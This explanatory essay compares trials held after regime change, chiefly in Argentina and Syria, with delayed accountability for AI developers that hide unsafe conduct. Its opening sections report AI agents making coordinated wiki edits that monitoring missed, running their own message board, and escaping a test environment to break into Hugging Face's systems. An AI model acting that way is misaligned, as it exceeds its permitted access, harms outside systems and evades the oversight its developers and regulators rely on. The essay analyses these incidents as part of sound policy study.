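# Trials after regime change and delayed accountability for AI developers that hide unsafe conduct

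## What is being compared, and what would make the comparison hold?

Governments that murder, torture or abduct people as a matter of policy are seldom held accountable in their own courts. Any trial usually comes after those who gave the orders have lost power. If an AI developer, a company that trains advanced AI models, conceals unsafe conduct, does accountability also have to wait until the company has new leaders or owners, or until new officials regulate it?

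Argentina is a standard example of trials after regime change. Military officers ruled the country from 1976 to 1983, and their forces abducted and killed thousands of people. Relatives petitioned for habeas corpus, which requires the authorities to produce a detained person, but judges dismissed nearly all the petitions. No court charged the commanders. In 1985, under an elected government, a civilian court tried nine of them and convicted five.

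On the company side, the example is OpenAI. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, left more than 15,000 edits on a German programming wiki in May and June 2026 and appear to have coordinated with one another there. Two outside researchers found the edits by searching the open web. OpenAI had known about the May incident and had not disclosed it, according to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed silent for weeks. The wiki edits are far less serious than murder, and the cases are alike only in that the people who knew what had happened had a good deal to lose if it came out.

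### State crimes and changes of regime

A state crime is a serious offence, such as murder, torture or enforced disappearance, that officials commit as part of government policy or under government protection. Prosecuting one requires a witness willing to talk, police willing to investigate, someone to hand over the files, a prosecutor to bring the charge and a judge to convict. A government in power appoints, pays or frightens most of these people, and the prosecution fails if any one of them doesn't act.

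The state may also lack standing to punish. People normally accept that it may punish because it is not a party to the wrong. Murphy (2022), in *Technology and Transitional Justice*, points out that this justification fails when the state's own agents committed the wrong. The problem can persist after a repressive regime falls, since many of the same people may go on running the security forces.

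A change of regime in a state replaces both the rulers and the rules by which they hold power. For a company, the term has to cover changes of leadership, ownership or regulators, any of which can happen without the others. A board can dismiss a chief executive while the shareholders stay the same, and an election can replace every senior regulator while the company's staff stay the same. The claim that accountability at a company "needs a change of regime" is therefore incomplete unless the kind of change is specified.

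Transitional justice is what a society does about abuses committed under an earlier government or in a war. The United Nations has used a similar definition since 2004. *What is Transitional Justice for the United Nations?*, a guide from the UN's information centre in Brussels (UNRIC), groups the work under truth-seeking, criminal justice, reparation and guarantees that the abuses will not recur. Criminal trials are one part of it, alongside truth commissions, dismissals of officials and, often, amnesties, laws that bar prosecution for a class of past acts.

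The term "transitional justice" dates from the 1980s, when dictatorships were giving way in Latin America and Eastern Europe. The field's results have been mixed. Revkin, Alrababah and Myrick's 2024 review, *Evidence-Based Transitional Justice*, found many studies in which well-known tribunals and commissions had failed to build peace and achieve reconciliation. Cambodia's Khmer Rouge tribunal convicted three people in eleven years and cost nearly $300 million. So states often fall short of the standard that the comparison would apply to companies.

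Murphy defines transitional justice more narrowly than the UN does. In Murphy's account, it deals with wrongs so normalised that members of the targeted group must arrange their lives around them. Groups commit these wrongs against other groups, typically with state actors taking part, in societies with pervasive inequality, an uncertain future and unsettled authority. By that test, a company that hides a safety incident from its regulator is not a case for transitional justice. The comparison must therefore be limited to the field's findings on when accountability arrives and what delays it.

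### Hidden unsafe conduct

Hidden unsafe conduct means dangerous practices or incidents that a developer knows about and either does not disclose or describes falsely to regulators, investors, affected parties or the public.

Unsafe conduct is hidden, rather than accidental, only if the developer knows about it. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that much of the AI industry relies on to share models. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) recounts that the developer Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs, found three intrusions it had missed, and disclosed them. The intrusions were accidents until that review, but would have become hidden unsafe conduct if Anthropic had then kept the findings to itself. The line is not sharp, because a company may reasonably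 take some time to work out what happened before disclosing it. How to classify the wiki case depends on when OpenAI understood what its agents had done.

The definition also excludes openly disclosed risks. A developer that publicly warns that its model could help attackers and releases it anyway may be reckless, but it has not hidden the risk, so people can learn about it without waiting for new management.

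Hidden conduct may also be lawful. Slabe cites Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new US state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report even the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Exposure, investigation and punishment

Accountability has three stages, which can be years apart. The facts become known (exposure), an authority compels answers (investigation), and a court or regulator imposes a penalty (punishment).

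Exposure in Argentina began while the officers still ruled. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, an international body, visited in 1979 and published its findings the next year. An official inquiry with access to the former detention centres, and then the convictions, came only after the elected government took office. Asking only whether "accountability" came after the change of regime would miss this difference in timing.

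An investigation can also be completed without a criminal conviction. In Brazil, an amnesty from the dictatorship still shields those who took part in its abuses. When union members and human rights groups brought a case against Volkswagen over its conduct in those years, they framed it as a preliminary investigation so that the amnesty would not apply. According to OpenGlobalRights' *How corporate accountability is reshaping the practice of transitional justice*, the company agreed after five years of inquiry to pay reparations and issue a public statement about the facts that prosecutors had verified.

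The Hugging Face intrusion had reached a similar midpoint by the end of August 2026. OpenAI had published a postmortem and Alabama had subpoenaed it under consumer-protection law, but Slabe thought no criminal offence squarely fitted what had happened.

### What scholars have already compared

Writers on transitional justice have mostly treated the state as the party to hold accountable. Baldi (2026), in *Business Involvement in Reparations and Transitional Justice*, gives several reasons why companies have received little attention in the field. New governments have little money and pursue the principal perpetrators first. International standards on corporate complicity are fragmented and often not binding. Large businesses can also obstruct proceedings, which the literature calls "veto power".

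Companies have faced some scrutiny, though. According to OpenGlobalRights, a database last updated in 2024 lists 156 judicial actions over corporate complicity in dictatorships and armed conflicts, not counting those about the Second World War and the Holocaust. Of the 57 final truth commission reports available to the public, 28 mention companies, businesspeople or business associations.

These cases show that courts and commissions can pursue a company decades later. But the companies were generally accomplices to a government or an armed group, and the regime that changed was the state's. Brazilian prosecutors, for example, could open their inquiry into Volkswagen without anyone first replacing its management. The cases are therefore very weak evidence of what happens after a company's own leaders or owners change.

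The same limit applies to the work closest to the technology industry. *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity* (2024) argues for bringing Meta, the owner of Facebook, into transitional justice processes, with the civil war in Ethiopia as its main example. It argues that if Facebook's algorithms reward whatever holds attention, and so help produce speech that incites violence, Meta is a co-creator of that speech and not just its host. Criminal responsibility would then depend on whether Meta could foresee the effects of its algorithms, with no need to show that it wanted the violence. A foreseeability standard would suit AI developers, who rarely intend the harm their systems do. However, the paper deals with complicity in atrocity, which is very different from concealing a failed safety test.

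The criminologists Kramer, Michalowski and Kauzlarich (2002), in *The origins and development of the concept and theory of state-corporate crime*, define state-corporate crime as criminal acts that occur when government and business institutions pursue a goal in direct cooperation. An early case study by Kramer examined the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA and a contractor had decided to launch despite engineers' warnings.

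*A Critical Introduction to State-Corporate Crime* (2010) describes the main varieties of such crime, of which state-facilitated corporate crime is the most relevant to AI. In this variety, regulators fail to restrain a business, either because they collude with it or because they share goals with it that strict enforcement would hamper. A government that wants its national AI companies to outpace their rivals could fit that description even if no official took a bribe. If so, comparing a company to a regime is too simple, because the government's own aims would be part of the obstacle to accountability.

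Most writing on AI and transitional justice addresses other questions. Teo (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Transitional Justice*, mainly discusses AI as a tool for documenting abuses and as a danger to societies recovering from them, and finds that no effort to govern AI directly includes the goals of accountability or reconciliation. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) studies what happens after someone acknowledges a harm done by AI, but draws on punitive, restorative and transformative justice rather than transitional justice.

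The most direct comparison comes from *Holly's basilisk*, a polemical 2026 essay by Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development. Elmore imagines "the Berkeley trials", held after a disaster large enough to turn the public against AI but small enough to survive. Elmore expects the defendants to plead that no law forbade what they did, and answers that defendants at Nuremberg made the same plea. The essay is a warning to people who work at AI companies, and it offers no evidence that such trials are likely. It also concerns open rather than hidden conduct, since Elmore's complaint is that the companies kept building AI while talking constantly about the danger. In the essay, a catastrophe leads to the trials, and no change of management or ownership is needed.

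Beyond that essay, the comparison between AI developers and outgoing regimes has no settled literature. The strength of the analogy depends on whether the things that delay accountability for states also exist in companies.

### Five conditions

The analogy holds fully only if all five of the following conditions are met. Each could be met for some developers or kinds of conduct but not for others.

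1. The offender controls those who would prosecute. This is what makes waiting necessary. If an independent prosecutor can act today, nobody needs a change of regime first. No company appoints the attorney general, so for AI developers the issue is whether money, lobbying or a government's own ambitions can have a similar effect.

2. The offender holds the evidence. A regime has its secret files, and a developer has its test results, internal messages and records of what its models did. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that the opacity of AI labs makes it hard to verify their safety claims or to establish liability after a harm. The law professor Anat Lior, whom Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes, is less worried: if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. But the inference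 needs an event that outsiders can see, and a dangerous test that ended without visible damage does not supply one.

3. The conduct was already an offence at the time. Murder was a crime in Argentina throughout the years of military rule. Where no such law exists, a later court must either let the conduct go or resort to retroactivity, which means punishing an act under a law that did not exist when someone did it. Slabe thinks the gap is real for autonomous AI agents, because an AI is not a legal person and the American and English rules on corporate crime look for a human being with a guilty mind. Slabe proposes a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI system, but unless legislators made it retroactive, it would reach only later incidents.

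4. Successors gain by exposing what their predecessors did. Without a motive to open the files, a change of regime changes little. A new government can discredit its rivals by putting them on trial, yet it may hold back where business is concerned. Baldi describes how Tunisia's truth commission documented corporate involvement in corruption under the ousted president Ben Ali, only for a 2015 bill to propose shielding businesspeople from accountability, reportedly after lobbying. The new owner of an AI developer might have even less to gain, because the company it has just bought could have to pay the fine.

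5. The harm leaves time to wait. A murder trial that comes ten years late is an injustice to the victims' families, but a court can still hold it. Some of the harms that people fear from AI might leave no working court, or no company able to pay. *Noema's Your AI Breaks It?* explains how this weakens the threat of liability beforehand: once the possible damage exceeds what a company could ever pay, making its system more dangerous still costs it nothing extra. The essay's remedy is to impose punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have ended in catastrophe, so that the company pays for the risk while there is still someone to collect.

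## Are state crimes tried only after a change of regime?

Researchers have counted human rights prosecutions around the world since 1970, and most follow a political upheaval of some kind. This is to be expected where a government controls the police and prosecutors who would have to act against it, since its officials should seldom face trial until it falls. However, a sizeable minority of prosecutions do not follow an upheaval, and many upheavals lead to no trial at all.

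### When prosecutions happen

The Transitional Justice Research Collaborative, a joint project of several universities, catalogued prosecutions from 1970 to 2010. *The Difference Law Makes* (2017), a study of national laws against genocide and crimes against humanity, sorts those prosecutions by political setting.

| Setting | Share of prosecutions |
|---|---|
| After a democratic transition | 64.6% |
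| After a civil war | 32.3% |
| Within two years of a change of leader | about 48% |
| Stable country, none of the above | 20% |

The shares add up to far more than 100% because one prosecution can belong in several rows. Peru, for example, came out of both authoritarian rule and an internal war in the late 1990s. The fall of a dictatorship also normally brings in a new leader. The first three rows add up to about 145%, but only 80% of prosecutions belong in any of them. At least about a third of all prosecutions must therefore have taken place in two or more of these settings, which makes it hard to tell which setting mattered.

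The database counts a prosecution once a case against a state agent over human rights abuses has reached a domestic court, following an arrest warrant or an indictment. It doesn't require a conviction, and the crime need not predate the transition. If an Argentine police officer beat a prisoner in 2004 and went on trial in 2005, the case would count as following a democratic transition, although the generals had lost power two decades earlier. So the 64.6% overstates how many trials deal with an old regime's crimes. The 20% in stable countries has a similar problem. A democracy that tries a prison guard for assault is enforcing its own rules, and the assault is a state crime only if the government ordered it or protected the guard.

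The figure for changes of leader, 48%, is the least informative. In a country that replaced its leader every four years, half of all days would fall within two years after a change, and so would about half of all prosecutions, even if prosecutions and changes of leader were unrelated. *The Difference Law Makes* uses the figure to argue that new governments do not direct most trials, since at least 52% of prosecutions took place without a recent change of leader.

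The evidence for a link with democratic transitions is stronger. The study follows 100 countries from the year of their transition, or of their independence from an autocratic state, up to 2010, which gives 2,103 country-years (one for each country in each year). If 192 countries had existed throughout those 41 years, the world total would be about 7,900. Many did not, so the true total is lower. The transitional countries therefore account for only roughly a quarter to a third of all country-years, but they produced nearly two thirds of the prosecutions.

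Even this comparison uses counts of trials, when the ideal measure would be trials per crime. Stable democracies such as Sweden face few demands to prosecute state agents, so a low number of trials there is not evidence that their courts are unwilling to try them.

*Introducing the Transitional Justice Evaluation Tools (TJET) database* (Dancy, Thoms and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor to the Collaborative's data. TJET covers every country from 1970 to 2020 and holds records of more than 6,000 prosecutions. It deals with part of the policing problem by separating "regular" prosecutions, over abuses in routine police or prison work, from "transitional" ones, over acts that predate a democratic transition. It also records whether the accused were heads of state, other senior figures or rank and file. Researchers can use these two variables to test whether the need to wait for a change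 of regime applies mainly to senior figures, which the older percentages cannot show.

The newer data also show that prosecutions peaked in 2010 and then declined. *New trends in transitional justice*, written by the TJET team for OpenGlobalRights, reports a recent fall in domestic human rights prosecutions and says that the supply of justice has not kept pace with demand, while democracy has retreated and war has returned. If trials depend on regimes falling, fewer transitions to democracy should mean fewer trials, which fits the decline. Another possible explanation is that truth commissions are replacing some trials. They have become more common since 2015, and the team suggests, while calling it speculation, that leaders reluctant to try their own security forces may find a commission more convenient.

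### How many transitions lead to trials?

The 64.6% is the share of trials that follow a change of regime, so it does not show that about two thirds of transitions lead to trials. Suppose, for example, that 100 countries change regime and another 100 do not. If 20 of the countries that changed hold four trials each, and the stable countries hold 20 trials in total, then 80% of trials follow a change of regime, but only 20% of changes lead to a trial.

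Now suppose that 80 of the countries that changed hold one trial each, and everything else stays the same. The share of trials that follow a change of regime is still 80%, but the share of changes that lead to a trial rises from 20% to 80%. Victims who want to know whether a dictatorship's fall will bring them justice need the second share, which can't be calculated from a count of trials alone.

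In *The Impact of Human Rights Trials in Latin America*, Sikkink and Walling (2007) estimate that roughly 58% of new or transitional countries held at least one transitional human rights trial. Working largely from the US State Department's annual human rights reports for 1979 to 2004, they found 49 countries that had held one, out of about 84 that could have. They reached the 84 by starting from 192 countries and excluding the 41 that were already democracies in 1974 and the 67 that had never attempted a transition. More than two thirds of the new or transitional countries had a trial, a truth commission or both.

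The 58% figure is generous, because one trial of one official is enough to include a country. Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues (2019), in *Behind Bars and Bargains*, contrast Argentina, where prosecutors have pursued hundreds of former state agents, with South Korea, where they tried only a handful. Domestic proceedings are also concentrated in the Americas, which account for 54% of the country-years in which Sikkink and Walling found any under way.

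*The Difference Law Makes* separately counts trials for crimes committed before democratisation. Its 100 countries began 548 of these trials, in 267 of 2,103 country-years, or about 13%. This is lower than the 58% mainly because it is a yearly rate, so a country that held one big trial in two decades counts in full towards the 58% but adds only one year to the 13%. In most years, then, a country that has left authoritarian rule opens no new case against its former rulers. Courts had reached 358 verdicts, including acquittals, by 2010.

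Many transitions produce no trial, partly because the old rulers may leave office without losing all their power. *Truth commissions, trials*, a comparison of around 30 countries, mainly in Latin America and Africa, finds that new governments lean more towards trials when the outgoing regime is weaker. How much the public demands truth and justice also matters.

Trials can begin many years after a change of regime. TJET records hundreds of truth and justice measures that governments and courts began more than five years after such a change, including some in Chile and South Korea. These cases contradict the political scientist Samuel Huntington's 1991 view, recalled by Sikkink and Walling, that justice in a new democracy comes quickly or never. A country among the 42% that had held no trial by 2004 may therefore have held one since.

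### Trials under a government that stays in power

Some governments put their own officials on trial. But *Transitional justice in the world, 1970-2007* (Olsen, Payne and Reiter, 2010) finds that courts rarely prosecute those in power for human rights violations. In civil wars, the defendants are rebels rather than state agents. After authoritarian rule, courts try the former rulers but not opponents who committed crimes. In both settings, most of the people on trial lack power at the time.

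Junior officials are the main exception. A government can try a police officer for torture without admitting that anyone ordered it, and a conviction may even help it blame the abuse on one individual. But it relies on the police and the army to keep order, and *The Difference Law Makes* points out that it may lose their support if it punishes too many of them. In the late 1980s, sustained efforts to prosecute soldiers provoked attempted coups in Argentina and the Philippines. Both countries had already changed regime, and a government that had itself ordered the abuses would have even less reason to take the risk.

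Trials of this kind therefore show that state crimes are sometimes tried without a change of regime, but they do little for victims who want to see the planners in court. People may also suspect that the government is choosing which of its people to give up.

A survey in Ethiopia offers some evidence of how victims view domestic trials when the regime has not changed. The TJET team surveyed more than 6,600 adults there in 2023, a year after the end of the war between the federal government and forces in the northern region of Tigray. Nationwide, 64% favoured trials in domestic courts, either existing or new. In Tigray 2% did, while 87% wanted an international court or a hybrid one with both national and foreign elements. The government that had fought the war was still in office and would have had a large say in any domestic court. The team write that the government seems to have since lost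 interest in transitional justice as international attention has moved elsewhere.

### Foreign courts and international warrants

Under the principle of universal jurisdiction, any state may try certain grave crimes, such as torture and genocide, wherever they took place and whatever the nationality of those involved. A prosecutor in another country does not depend on the accused officials' government, so in theory the prosecutor does not have to wait for that government to fall.

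Universal jurisdiction trials have become more common. Langer and Eason (2019), in *The Quiet Expansion of Universal Jurisdiction*, surveyed all the complaints they could find from 1961 to 2017. Courts completed more such trials in the last ten years of that period than in the previous twenty, and substantially more than the International Criminal Court had completed. TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review* (2026) covers 86 cases in 20 countries, some of them based on related forms of jurisdiction over crimes abroad. In 2025, 34 new cases opened or became public, and courts handed down 23 convictions.

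When another country tries state crimes, the defendants are seldom the people who gave the orders. Langer and Eason found that most defendants were low-level, and that most investigations and trials concerned people who already lived in the prosecuting country. They call these defendants "low-cost" because trying them does little damage to the prosecuting state's relations with other governments. Which crimes reach court therefore depends heavily on who has emigrated, and the worst offenders may have stayed at home.

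An official who still has a government's backing is much harder to try. In 2022 a Swedish court did convict Hamid Nouri, a former Iranian prison official, while the Iranian regime was still in power, and sentenced him to life imprisonment over the mass killing of prisoners in 1988. Iran had protested against the trial, and in 2024 Sweden released Nouri in a prisoner exchange.

Foreign courts can also matter after a regime change if the former leaders remain protected. Augusto Pinochet gave up the Chilean presidency in 1990 but kept command of the army, and an amnesty hindered prosecution. In 1998 British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that a former head of state had no immunity from a charge of torture, though the government later let Pinochet go home on health grounds. Sikkink and Walling argue that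 foreign cases like this can restart proceedings at home, because many governments and many of the accused prefer a trial there.

International courts can charge leaders who are still in office, but they have no police force to arrest them. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia indicted Slobodan Milošević in 1999, while he was the country's president. The Serbian authorities handed him over in 2001, after he had lost power. *Achieving Accountability for Atrocity Crimes in an Era of Resistance* (Rapp, 2022) recounts that none of the 161 people indicted escaped justice, but the last fugitives went to The Hague only in 2011, 18 years after the tribunal's creation.

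The ICC currently offers less cause for optimism. TRIAL International reports that some member states have failed to arrest suspects on their territory. The United States has imposed sanctions on the court, and in 2025 five states announced that they intended to leave it. A warrant against a sitting leader can make the allegations official and foreign travel risky, but a trial still requires some government to make the arrest.

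### Syria before and after Assad

Syria has had trials both before and after a change of regime. Bashar al-Assad fought a civil war for nearly 14 years, until rebels overthrew him in December 2024. During the war, a UN commission of inquiry and a separate UN evidence-gathering body collected and analysed material about atrocities, but neither had the power to decide who was guilty. The atrocities were therefore exposed, and partly investigated, well before Assad fell.

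Some Syrian officials were punished before the regime fell, although not in Syria. *Should German Courts Prosecute Syrian International Crimes?* describes the case of Anwar Raslan, a colonel who oversaw investigations at a detention centre in Damascus. Human rights organisations say that prisoners there were starved, tortured and sexually assaulted, and that several died. Raslan defected, claimed asylum in Germany and lived there among other Syrians, some of whom had been prisoners at the same centre. In 2020 a court in Koblenz put him on trial with Eyad al-Gharib, a lower-ranking official who had also defected. It convicted al-Gharib in 2021 and sentenced Raslan to life imprisonment in January 2022, almost three years before the regime collapsed.

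This is a clear counterexample to the claim that state crimes come to trial only after a change of regime. But it depended on both men having left the regime's protection and on survivors having reached a country where Assad's police could not easily silence them. Assad and the commanders who stayed loyal remained out of reach.

Syrian courts reached their first judgments against senior figures of the old government in August 2026, 20 months after its fall. According to *A Verdict with No Public Record* (Abdulghany, 2026), the Fourth Criminal Court in Damascus sentenced eight people to death on 11 August, including Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and a former defence minister. Only one of the eight, the former security chief Atef Najib, was in the courtroom. Later that month the court sentenced Wassim al-Assad to death and the former Grand Mufti (the country's senior Muslim cleric) to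 life imprisonment. AFP's *Syria sentences Bashar al-Assad to death in absentia over atrocities* (2026) describes the ruling against Assad as the first of its kind under the new leaders.

Abdulghany regards this as a real but limited achievement. The court held that Syrian judges may try international crimes committed in Syria, that a former head of state has no immunity, and that neither amnesties nor limitation periods protected the defendants. It also ordered those convicted to compensate the victims who had joined the case. But by 19 November it had not published a reasoned judgment, so outsiders could not check how it had reached its conclusions. This serious flaw makes the trial harder to trust, especially because the new leaders, whose rise to power made the trial possible, gain politically from seeing their enemies condemned.

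The process was still under way in December. The defendants who were present could appeal, but those tried in their absence could not. On 1 December the same court held a session in the trial of two more former officials, Daas Hassan Ali and Adel Issa. They are charged with crimes against humanity that include killing children under 15, shelling the eastern city of Deir Ezzor, and using informants to track down and arrest activists. Hammoud (2026) reported the session in *Damascus court holds trial session for two deposed regime officials*, written for the state news agency, which now answers to the new government.

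### How strong a claim do the data support?

The data support the claim that a country's own courts rarely try the people who ordered state crimes while those people still hold power, but not the broader claim that state crimes are tried only after a change of regime. Olsen and colleagues' finding is the most direct evidence for the narrower claim. The 64.6% figure is weaker evidence because it includes an unknown number of ordinary police cases, and the 48% figure adds very little.

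Losing the government's protection seems to matter more than the change of regime. When a regime falls, many of its officials may lose that protection at once, though some can keep it through a negotiated exit or refuge abroad. Raslan and al-Gharib lost it individually when they defected. The nearest equivalent in a company would be a manager who has resigned or been dismissed, and whom an outside prosecutor can then question while the same owners and chief executive remain in place.

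Going by Sikkink and Walling's figure of 58%, predicting that trials will follow a change of regime is not much more reliable than a coin toss. The prediction is even less reliable if "trials" means a sustained effort to prosecute those at the top.

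## What does a change of regime make possible, and what can undo it?

Whether trials follow the fall of a regime depends partly on how the old rulers leave. In a ruptured transition, they lose power through military defeat, revolt or some other collapse, and set no terms. In a negotiated transition, they leave on agreed terms, often including protection from trial. Argentina in 1983 is the usual example of a rupture, and Chile in 1990 of a negotiated exit. Argentina convicted five of its former rulers within two years, freed them within another five years, and began trying officers in large numbers only after 2005. Chile started with hardly any trials but has since convicted hundreds of former agents. The way the rulers left mattered a great deal in the early years but did not permanently settle the outcome in either country.

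### Argentina, 1983 to 1985

Britain's victory in the Falklands War of 1982 destroyed the Argentine junta's remaining authority, and the officers called elections because they could no longer govern. Before giving up power, they tried to protect themselves by ordering the destruction of files on detainees and, in September 1983, decreeing an amnesty for the "war against subversion", their name for the campaign of abductions. They had defended the campaign as a war for years. Amnesty International's *The Full Stop and Due Obedience Laws and International Law* (2003) quotes General Santiago Omar Riveros, who told an inter-American defence body in 1980 that the forces had fought with written orders from each high command.

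The election decided whether the amnesty would survive. Ítalo Luder, the Peronist candidate, maintained that its effects were irreversible. Raúl Alfonsín, of the rival Radical party, promised to annul it, won, and took office on 10 December 1983. Congress annulled it before the end of the month. This first obstacle, the legal bar, was easy to remove because the officers had nothing left to bargain with.

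The second obstacle was that the armed forces judged their own members. Alfonsín did not remove it at once. A law of February 1984 let the military's highest court try the commanders first, in the hope that the forces would discipline themselves. In September that court reported that it saw nothing objectionable in the commanders' orders. But the law also let a civilian court take over a stalled case, and in October the federal appeals court in Buenos Aires did so.

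The third obstacle was evidence, since the officers had burned many of their files. Alfonsín had set up a truth commission, CONADEP, in the first week of the new government. It could not compel anyone to testify, but survivors and relatives came forward in large numbers. Its members took former prisoners back to the buildings where they had been held, to check their descriptions against the rooms. *Nunca Más* ("Never Again"), the commission's report of September 1984, documented 8,960 people still missing and about 340 secret detention centres. The prosecutors, Julio Strassera and Luis Moreno Ocampo, built their case largely from this material. They selected 709 incidents from different parts of the country and different years, to prove a single plan without having to prove every abduction.

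More than 800 witnesses gave evidence between April and August 1985. The commanders faced charges under the ordinary criminal code, including murder, unlawful detention, torture and robbery. No witness had seen a commander kill anyone. The court held the commanders responsible because they had controlled the organisation that did the killing, but it held each one responsible only for the crimes of his own service, so the results were very unequal.

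| Commander | Service | Verdict, December 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Jorge Videla | Army | Life |
| Emilio Massera | Navy | Life |
| Roberto Viola | Army | 17 years |
| Armando Lambruschini | Navy | 8 years |
| Orlando Agosti | Air force | 4½ years |
| Leopoldo Galtieri | Army | Acquitted |
| Jorge Anaya | Navy | Acquitted |
| Omar Graffigna | Air force | Acquitted |
| Basilio Lami Dozo | Air force | Acquitted |

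Within two years, the change of regime had allowed a civilian court, an official inquiry and a public trial, but the officer corps was unchanged and still had the weapons.

### Was it victors' justice?

Trials after a change of regime invite the accusation of victors' justice, meaning that the winners punish the losers' crimes and overlook their own. Argentine officers made this accusation from the start. Alfonsín had tried to prevent it by signing two decrees on the same day in December 1983, one to prosecute the nine commanders and one to prosecute seven leaders of the left-wing guerrilla groups that had carried out killings and kidnappings in the 1970s. The best known of the seven, Mario Firmenich of the Montoneros, received a 30-year sentence in 1987.

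Human rights groups objected to the pairing for a different reason. They said it treated guerrilla violence and state terror as equivalent evils, when the state had killed far more people and had done so using the police and courts that were supposed to protect them. Their comparison of the crimes seems right, but the two decrees and the four acquittals were still an effective defence against the charge of bias. The new government was also an unusual victor, since Britain had beaten the junta.

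The charge has more force against the trials held since 2005. Argentine courts have allowed state agents to be prosecuted decades later because their acts were crimes against humanity, but have generally treated guerrilla killings as ordinary crimes for which the time limit on prosecution had passed. The distinction has a legal basis in the use of state power against civilians, but to the family of someone the guerrillas murdered it looks like a double standard. This unequal treatment doesn't make the officers' convictions unsound, because their guilt doesn't depend on whether others were tried.

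Ancient Athens faced a similar problem after the fall of the Thirty Tyrants, who had killed 5 to 10% of the population. Nalepa and Remington (2023) recount in *Transitional justice options for post-war Russia* that the restored democracy tried the Thirty and their immediate subordinates, gave amnesty to about 3,000 supporters, and required everyone to give up private revenge. This settlement broke the cycle of retaliation seen in other Greek cities, but it also let Athenians pretend that most of them had been victims, when many had collaborated. Trying only a few people reduces the appearance of revenge, but it may leave what others did unacknowledged.

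### The army pushes back

The judges in the 1985 trial had also ordered further inquiries into the officers who carried out the commanders' plans, and hundreds of serving men could now be tried. Alfonsín wanted to limit the trials. In December 1986 Congress passed the Full Stop law, which gave courts 60 days to summon suspects and closed the case against anyone they had not summoned by then. The law backfired, as judges worked through their summer holiday and summoned more than 300 people before the deadline.

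At Easter 1987 an army major refused to appear before a court in Córdoba, and officers led by Lieutenant Colonel Aldo Rico seized an infantry school outside Buenos Aires. The generals nominally loyal to the government did not put down the revolt, and Alfonsín had to talk to the rebels in person. In June Congress passed the Due Obedience law, which left only a few dozen officers who could still face trial. It required courts to presume, without allowing proof to the contrary, that soldiers had acted in the line of duty, and it extended this presumption to senior officers who had not made the decisions.

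The legal bar to prosecution had returned, this time enacted by an elected congress under threat of force. But the Due Obedience law did not cover rape, the theft of real estate or the abduction of children. The exception for abduction mattered later, because the military had taken babies from women who gave birth in captivity and handed them to other families.

Further revolts followed in 1988. In October 1989 Carlos Menem, the Peronist who had succeeded Alfonsín that year, pardoned most of the officers still facing trial, along with mutineers and guerrillas. Loyal troops crushed a last revolt in December 1990. At the end of that month Menem pardoned Firmenich and the convicted commanders, including Videla and Massera, who were released about five years after receiving life sentences.

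By then almost none of the punishment remained. The exposure lasted, because a pardon could not make people forget what 800 witnesses had said in public, and *Nunca Más* stayed in print. Punishment was by far the easiest of the three stages of accountability to reverse.

### Trials that could only find the truth

In 1995 Adolfo Scilingo, a former naval officer, told a journalist that the navy had drugged prisoners and thrown them from aircraft into the Atlantic. His account did not change the law, but Human Rights Watch (2001) credits it with spurring Argentine human rights groups to return to the courts.

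Since nobody could be punished, relatives of the missing asked judges to investigate instead. They argued that families had a right to know what had happened, and that the amnesty barred only punishment. From the late 1990s, courts in La Plata and other cities held "truth trials", in which judges summoned witnesses, including former officers, and collected documents, but had no power to convict. The trials kept evidence and witnesses' memories from being lost while the amnesty was in force.

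The staff of the old security services were still a problem. *Accountability by Numbers* (2019), which introduces a dataset of dismissals, vetting and truth commissions, records that the Argentine government removed more than 1,500 agents implicated in the "dirty war" from the intelligence services in early 2000, more than 16 years after the junta fell. Officials said they made up nearly half of military intelligence personnel.

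The legal breakthrough came from a case of child abduction, a crime the two amnesty laws did not cover. In 1978, police had seized José Poblete, Gertrudis Hlaczik and their baby daughter. The parents never reappeared, and the daughter grew up with a military family. A court could try the policeman Julio Simón over the daughter's abduction, but the laws barred it from trying him over her parents' torture and disappearance. A human rights organisation, the Center for Legal and Social Studies, asked for a ruling on the parents' case as well, and on 6 March 2001 the federal judge Gabriel Cavallo declared both laws unconstitutional.

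The government's reluctance was now a separate obstacle to trials. Human Rights Watch notes that in August 2001 the government refused to extradite the naval intelligence officer Alfredo Astiz to Italy or France, and in November it turned down requests from Spain and Germany for 19 more former officers. This changed in 2003, when Néstor Kirchner became president, replaced much of the military command and backed a bill to annul the amnesty laws. Congress passed the bill that August. Several Supreme Court judges resigned or lost their posts in the same period, and the government appointed replacements.

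In June 2005 the Supreme Court upheld the annulment in Simón's case by seven votes to one. It relied on Argentina's obligations under human rights treaties, which raised hard questions about punishing people under rules adopted after their acts. La Voz de San Justo's *A 50 años de la dictadura militar* (2026) reports that the court also held in 2004 that crimes against humanity have no limitation period, and struck down the military pardons in 2007. The 2007 case concerned the pardon of General Riveros, who in 1980 had spoken proudly of written orders. A court sentenced him to life in 2009.

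Argentina was a democracy from 1990 to 2005, with no further change of regime. A confession, persistent lawyers, a president with different priorities and some new judges removed the obstacles to trials in those years. The fall of the junta had made all of these possible, though it had not caused them.

### The count in 2026

The latest official figures are in *Estado actual del proceso de juzgamiento de crímenes contra la humanidad* (2026), from the specialist prosecutors' office, the Procuraduría de Crímenes contra la Humanidad. By 16 June 2026 courts had convicted 1,245 people and acquitted 250. La Arena's *Crímenes en la dictadura* (2026) confirms that the count starts in 2006, when trials resumed, so the figures exclude the convictions of 1985.

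An acquittal rate of about one in six suggests that the courts are weighing the evidence. But the delay has clearly done harm. Prosecutors have investigated 3,902 people, of whom 1,791 have died, 1,261 of them apparently before any verdict. Of the 519 in detention, 440 are under house arrest. Half a century after the coup, 281 of the 720 cases are still under investigation.

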